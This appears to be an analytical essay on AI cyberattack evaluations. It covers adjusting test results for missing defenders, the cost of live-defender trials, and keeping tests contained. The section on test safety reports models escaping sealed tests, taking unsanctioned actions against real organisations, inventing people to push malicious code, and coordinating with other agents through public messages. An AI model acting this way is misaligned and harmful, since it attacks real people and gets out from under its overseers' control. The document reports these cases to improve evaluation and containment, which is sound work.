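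Underestimating a model's danger can also do more lasting harm than overestimating it. A developer can later lift restrictions on a harmless model, but nobody can undo a serious attack on a power grid. Nobody has measured how the newest models do against professional defenders, so a developer that insisted on a figure that accounts for such defenders would have to release the model before it had one. Guo and colleagues also expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, which is another reason for caution.

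A critic of this view can reply that weakly defended organisations were already easy to break into, as the National Cyber Security Centre's November findings suggest. Withholding GPT-6.2 Astra does little to protect a hospital that a free model can already break into. Those who argue for precaution therefore have to show what the new model adds.

The best argument for acting on results from undefended tests concerns organisations that have good preventive controls but nobody monitoring their networks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates only "High" for cybersecurity, failed every attempt on Zero Energy, while both Astra models broke in. For these organisations, the newest models make a real difference, and the results need no correction for a security team. The number of such organisations is probably the most important unknown in the dispute. If most organisations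 that harden their networks also monitor them, the case for acting on undefended results is much weaker.

Those who want results corrected for the missing opponent point to the harm done by exaggerating risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the company's safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), a flagged task stops if the customer is using the model through OpenAI's API. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. If a real security team would have stopped most of the feared attacks anyway, much of this disruption and extra computing adds little safety.

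Exaggeration can also lead defenders to spend money on the wrong things. A hospital director who reads that AI can break into a hardened network might buy more hardening, even though the test left out the security staff who might have caught the attack. Some of the capabilities that worried developers seemed easy to counter. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that models able to work alone for longer were making brute-force attacks more practical, and such attacks are noisy enough for most monitoring to catch. Meserole, who considers the threat real, also told the subcommittee that cyber risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate", and called for tests based on realistic threats.

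This position is weak because it relies on a discount nobody has measured. Developers would benefit commercially from a large discount, and could always find a security team good enough to justify it. A discount measured against one model may also be wrong for the next. And OpenAI's response to the undefended results was fairly moderate. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, then released the model two days after confirming that it was Critical, limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

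On present evidence, precaution seems the better guide to how a developer should treat a new model, because it has so far caused only weeks of delay and some frustrated customers. It is a worse guide to how organisations should spend their security budgets, because they know whether anyone is watching their own networks and can correct for that, which the developer can't.

### Decisions that the correction changes

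A correction affects a decision only if it moves the figure across the threshold for action.

Suppose the static score implies that unrestricted access to a model would cause $500 million of extra damage a year. Limiting access would prevent 80% of this, or $400 million, but cost legitimate users $100 million in lost work. If attackers choose companies at random, the correction in the table reduces the benefit to about $280 million, and the limits are still worthwhile. If the only serious danger is to companies with round-the-clock security teams, the benefit falls to about $38 million, and the limits cost more than they save. The developer therefore needs to know which targets account for most of the expected damage before it needs precise figures for how well any of them are defended.

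Release decisions at OpenAI depend less on the correction. A model that succeeds 7% of the time against a guarded network can still carry out such an attack, so its rating does not change. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. After that, the decision depends mostly on how well those safeguards work. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in one set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a user could make 20 independent attempts against Astra at that refusal rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 83%, so OpenAI also has to detect and ban persistent users. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download cannot ban users, and it cannot recall the model if the discount proves mistaken.

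A threshold based on expected harm, like Google DeepMind's, is more sensitive, because a correction from 73% to 7% could move a model across it without any change in what the model can do. A developer using such a threshold has more reason to pay for tests with defenders, but is also more tempted to assume that the defenders would do well.

Warnings to defenders hardly depend on the correction for the missing opponent, because a warning takes little effort and many of its readers have nobody watching their networks. Constantin reports that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy result. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues for giving defenders advanced AI quickly, during what it calls a "defender's window" before attackers have the same abilities. Both recommendations would hold whether a security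 team stopped half of the attacks or nine tenths.

The correction affects what a warning should recommend. If an ordinary security team would catch most AI attackers, a hospital with money for one improvement should probably pay somebody to watch its network. If the attackers would usually finish before anyone reacted, the money would be better spent on separating critical equipment from the rest of the network and keeping backups that an intruder cannot reach.

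## What tests with adaptive opponents cost

Every correction for the lack of an opponent in static tests depends on how often an attacker would succeed against a good security team. Measuring that rate for one AI system on an existing network would cost roughly $260,000, about 95% of which would go to paying the defenders. Building a network and keeping the test safe would cost extra.

### Building the network

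Constantin reports that the AI Security Institute took five months to design, build and secure the Zero Energy range. Assuming five engineers did the work at $15,000 a month each, labour cost $375,000. Testing ten models on the range would bring that to $37,500 per model, but two models beat it the first time it was used, so it may not stay useful for that many. Adding a live opponent could keep it useful for longer by revealing differences between models that all beat the range without one.

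Testers can also rent a network. SpecterOps' *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* advertises dozens of ready-made networks, which the company hosts and can run in several copies at once, but it lists no prices. These networks have known routes to the target, which makes partial progress easier to score but means using planted weaknesses, which Zero Energy's designers avoided. Renting also leaves testers dependent on the owner. Hack The Box, a security training company, closed the service that hosted the 15-minute contests between AI agents, so nobody can now repeat them, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues point out.

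Preparing a test environment for an opponent can take little work. The company and military networks already had monitoring software, so Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues added only two small virtual machines, one for each agent, to prepare them for the matches. Zero Energy would need more work, since it has no security operations centre and no simulated users for an attacker to hide among.

### Running the models

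| Test | What the price covers | Model cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | Fastest run, 5.3 hours | $50 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | Median run, 15.4 hours | $168 |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra | Median run, 42.6 hours | $429 |
| CyberArena, Claude Opus 5 | Average match of three 20-minute rounds | $30.60 |
| CyberArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | $17.70 |
| CyberArena, GLM-5.3 | Same | $4.70 |
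| MHBench, AI defenders | One-hour session | $1.31 to $63 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Zorz, at about $2.30 per million. At that rate, the 100 million tokens that the AI Security Institute allowed on its earlier ranges would cost about $230. Testers have little room to cut the budget, because the AI Security Institute and Irregular found in March 2026 that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

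The CyberArena prices, from 机器之心, cover one side of a match, so a match between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol costs about $48 for both sides. The price of a defender depends heavily on how testers deploy it. On the thirty-machine MHBench network, thirty copies of Opus 4.6 cost $63 a session, while a single copy defending every machine cost $1.31 and stopped the attacker just as completely. But these are prices of single sessions, and they vary oddly, with six copies of alias2-mini costing $51 on the smaller network and thirty copies costing $2.15 on the larger one.

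Tournaments need many matches, though not every possible one. Matching every pair of CyberArena's 12 systems once on each of the 40 tasks would take 2,640 matches. The organisers considered this unrealistic and ran 466 valid matches, choosing the ones likely to tell them most about the systems' relative strength. *SWE-Duel*, the tournament of coding agents, estimates that rating a new model costs about $243 against five well-chosen opponents and $379 against all ten. Under its rule, a newcomer to a field of 100 would need only eight matches.

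### Paying the defenders

A trial needs enough runs to distinguish a defender's effect from luck. Suppose an AI system succeeds in 80% of undefended runs, and testers want to know whether a security team lowers this to 50%. They accept a 5% risk of reporting a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. A standard approximation gives the number of runs in each group:

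n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5)² ≈ 36

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.84 to the 80% chance. A slightly more careful version of the formula gives 39.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking model | 78 runs × $168 | $13,104 |
| Defenders | 39 runs × 4 people × 16 hours × $100 | $249,600 |
| Total | | $262,704 |

The $100 hourly rate is an assumption and is probably low. Professional exercises rarely have public prices, but security professionals in the ARTEMIS study received $2,000 for up to ten hours' work, or at least $200 an hour. At that rate, the defenders would cost about $500,000. A static test is much cheaper. Kassianik and colleagues ran 39 CTF tasks three times each, with limits of $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt, so the whole set cost at most $94 to $246.

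Sixteen hours is also barely longer than GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. A 16-hour limit would cut off nearly half of that model's undefended runs, so testers would have to apply the same limit to defended and undefended runs or pay the defenders to stay longer. Slower attackers cost more to test. Four people at $100 an hour each would cost about $17,000 for a single run as long as GPT-6 Astra's median.

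Because undefended runs are so cheap, testers should do more of them than defended runs. Doing 125 undefended runs and 25 defended ones would cost $185,000 and give about the same chance of detecting the fall as an even split costing $263,000.

The size of the effect matters even more. Detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 65% takes about 138 runs in each group, and the defenders would cost $883,000. A large effect on an attacker that always succeeds takes far fewer runs to detect. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its undefended runs. If a security team halved its success rate, 12 defended runs would have about an 80% chance of showing the drop, and the defenders would cost $96,000 if the runs lasted 20 hours on average. The institute would have to add monitoring to the network and then repeat the undefended runs, but those runs would cost only about $2,000, at $168 each.

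Technical faults add to the cost. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that eight of ten runs by Claude Opus 4.5 on a rented practice network ended early because connections dropped or software froze. A fault in a staffed run can waste $6,400 of people's time. Even if only one run in ten failed, testers would need to plan about 44 defended runs to complete 39.

These sums are modest for a large developer or a government. The Washington think tank IFP estimates that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would need $13.7 million to monitor AI and run evaluations, and the $263,000 trial would cost about 2% of that.

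Time and people are probably harder to find. The institute spent four days in November testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, according to Constantin. Fitting 39 defended runs of 16 hours into four days would take about ten teams working at once, or 40 people on duty, plus others to relieve them. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some evaluators want outside testing during a model's training instead of right before release, because a model can do harm inside the company. An earlier start would also give testers time to recruit defenders.

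### When defenders differ

The calculation so far treats every security team as equally good. Suppose instead that half of all teams let the attacker succeed 28% of the time and the other half 72%. The average is still 50%, but results from the same team now resemble each other. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a number ρ, which runs from 0 (the team makes no difference) to 1 (each team always gets the same result). Here it is about 0.2. If each team faces m attacks, the number of defended runs has to rise by a factor of

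1 + (m − 1)ρ.

| Attacks per team | Teams | Defended runs | Cost of defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 39 | $249,600 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | $409,600 |
| 10 | 11 | 110 | $704,000 |

Hiring a new team for every attack gives the most information per dollar of wages, but it requires finding and briefing 39 teams. Hiring one good team for the whole trial is simpler, but it can't answer the question, because the result would be near 28% or near 72% depending on the team, and more runs would only measure that team more precisely.

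### Comparing one year's model with the next

The test changes as it runs because the defending team gains experience with every attack, learns the attackers' habits and may do worse late in a long shift.

For example, model A might succeed in 50% of runs against a defending team in January, and model B in 45% against the same team in July. If the testers run A again in July and it succeeds only 30% of the time, the team has improved and B is the stronger attacker, despite scoring lower than A did in January. Testers can therefore correct for changes in the defenders by running an old reference model alongside each new one. An openly available model is the safest choice of reference, because a developer can withdraw a closed one.

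Testing models against adaptive opponents is expensive when the defenders are people. Distinguishing a model that succeeds in 45% of runs from one that succeeds in 30% takes about 163 runs of each, or about $2.1 million in defenders' pay. Showing that a security team affects the results costs far less than showing which of two similar models performs better against it.

Testers can keep one team's experience from building up by drawing new defenders from the same large pool for each test, running the models in random order and not telling the defenders which model is attacking. This is only a partial remedy, because defenders across the profession will still improve as they see more AI attacks.

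Testers can save a fixed AI defender and reuse it unchanged, so it doesn't improve with practice between matches as human defenders can. *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026) tested attacking agents against fixed defenders in simulated networks of up to 1,010 machines, with 200 matches for each set-up. Using four human defenders for 200 matches of 16 hours each would cost $1.28 million, at $100 an hour per person.

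Even a frozen defender may become stronger or weaker if anything around it changes. Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *ARENA*, compared two automated defenders that detected attacks equally well. When the researchers changed the format of the monitoring data, the two performed differently because of how they read the data, not how well they recognised attacks. An upgrade to a range's monitoring software could therefore be mistaken for a change in the attacker.

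Testers can instead reuse a fixed set of attacks. *CyberDual* (2026), which sets AI attackers against AI systems that review changes to software, saves each working attack so that every later reviewer faces the same ones. Its proposed tournament, which nobody has run yet, would fix budgets and retries in advance and record the exact version of every model and tool. This allows a fair comparison of reviewers, but a saved attack cannot adapt when a reviewer blocks it, so the proposal also includes new adaptive attacks and unfamiliar attackers.

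### Keeping the test safe

The more freedom a test gives an AI attacker, the more it resembles a real attack, and the more damage the attacker can do outside the test. On 28 July 2026, the AI Security Institute noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. It had been running a cyber challenge in which seven models had open internet access and the developers' cyber filters were switched off. Its investigators found that, in ten of 122 runs, models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

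In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer refused. The institute stopped all the runs within about an hour and found no resulting harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 exceeded the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs.

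The incident also made the test a worse measurement, because some runs influenced others and a sample-size calculation assumes that they don't. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three intrusions into real organisations in 141,006 runs. Anthropic had searched its records after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped from a sealed test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's test instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner Irregular had left the connection open. In the case with the most serious impact, Claude reached a database with several hundred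 rows of real data.

That search missed some transcripts, and a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, was discovered in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no other case as serious.

These accidents provide a little evidence about real defenders. When Anthropic published its July account, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion, even though the AI attacker had not set out to hide. Two cases are weak evidence, especially since the models got in by basic methods that work best on weakly protected targets. But they are consistent with the view that a test without defenders is realistic for many victims.

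Testers mainly lost time because of the incidents. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. The UK's AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk ones and resumed most of its testing around 1 October, about two months later. The institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes, which are tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of test design.

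Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks outside testers to give the attacker no internet access by default, and to check this before every evaluation. The testers first have the model try to escape under close supervision. They also state the limits of the exercise as instructions, confirm that the task has a solution, and use a monitor to stop any run that breaks the limits. Having a person watch each of the 78 runs in the example for 16 hours, at $100 an hour, would add about $125,000. If software raised the alarms, one person might watch ten runs at once, which would reduce the added cost to about $12,500.

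Sealing the network makes the test less realistic, but it also prevents models from cheating by looking up solutions online. Opus 4.6 appeared to capture 19 of 27 flags on one practice network, but it had found published solutions, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could confirm only 14 of the captures.

A live opponent makes some of these precautions harder. The AI Security Institute thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking the rules, and in some of its runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. A good defender can make a solvable task impossible halfway through, so the attacker may be most likely to leave the test when the defence works best. Testers could reduce this risk by telling the attacker that it may stop and report failure, and by scoring that as an acceptable result. They would also have to keep the defenders'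 own laptops off the network, since attackers in earlier matches targeted the defender's computer. An expert quoted by Axios warns that no precaution can fully contain a system much smarter than its testers.

### Cheaper substitutes

Several methods reproduce part of what a security team does. The table ranks them from least to most complete, with the added cost of each for 39 runs of 16 hours.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses | Added cost |
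|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for alerts | Whether the attacker can work quietly when it has a reason to | Whether anyone would notice or act | Almost nothing |
| Analysts read the logs afterwards | Whether people would have spotted the attack | The effect of a response | About $7,800 |
| Scripted defender | Interruption and eviction | Any change of strategy | Mostly computing |
| AI defender | Changes of strategy during the attack | How people judge, hesitate and tire | About $800 to $39,000 |
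| Human team | All of these, for that team | How other teams would do | $249,600 |

Penalizing alerts is the obvious first step because software can apply the penalty to every run. The testers tell the attacker that it loses points for each alert, or that the run ends after a certain number. But real analysts ignore many alerts and sometimes notice an intruder who sets off none, so the score is a better measure of the attacker's restraint than of its chance of getting caught.

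Having analysts read the logs afterwards adds human judgement at a fraction of the price of live matches. The $7,800 figure is based on one analyst spending two hours on each run. The testers would mix in records of ordinary activity so that the analysts couldn't assume an attack, and would ask them to mark when they would have acted. Having ten analysts read the same record would show how much defenders differ, and would cost far less than ten live matches. However, an analyst reading a finished record cannot follow up a suspicion by inspecting a machine, and the attacker never has to cope with a defender searching for it.

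A scripted defender works best as a minimum standard, because an attacker that can't get past a few fixed rules is unlikely to get past a competent team.

For their price, AI defenders are the closest substitute for a human team. The cost range in the table is based on 16-hour runs at MHBench's hourly prices, but the true cost may be lower because MHBench's defenders did most of their work early. AI defenders may also miss things that people would notice, particularly if the attacker and the defender are the same model. In addition to 40-round games against people, Aref and colleagues ran automated games of 2,000 steps, repeated ten times, and stated that these were no substitute for the human sessions.

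Testers can use a few runs with human defenders to judge how far to trust the AI defender. Eight runs would cost about $51,000. If the attacker succeeded in two of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate against people would run from 3% to 65%, so wins and losses alone would reveal only a very large difference between the AI and human defenders. Testers would learn more from detection times. If the AI defender usually noticed the attacker after 20 minutes and the people took three hours, testers could delay the AI defender's alerts and rerun the cheap matches against it.

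A trial with 39 undefended runs, 39 against an AI defender and eight against a human team would cost about $66,000 to $105,000. It would measure the AI defender's effect fairly precisely but the human team's effect only roughly. A developer whose decision depends on the human team's effect would still need the larger trial.
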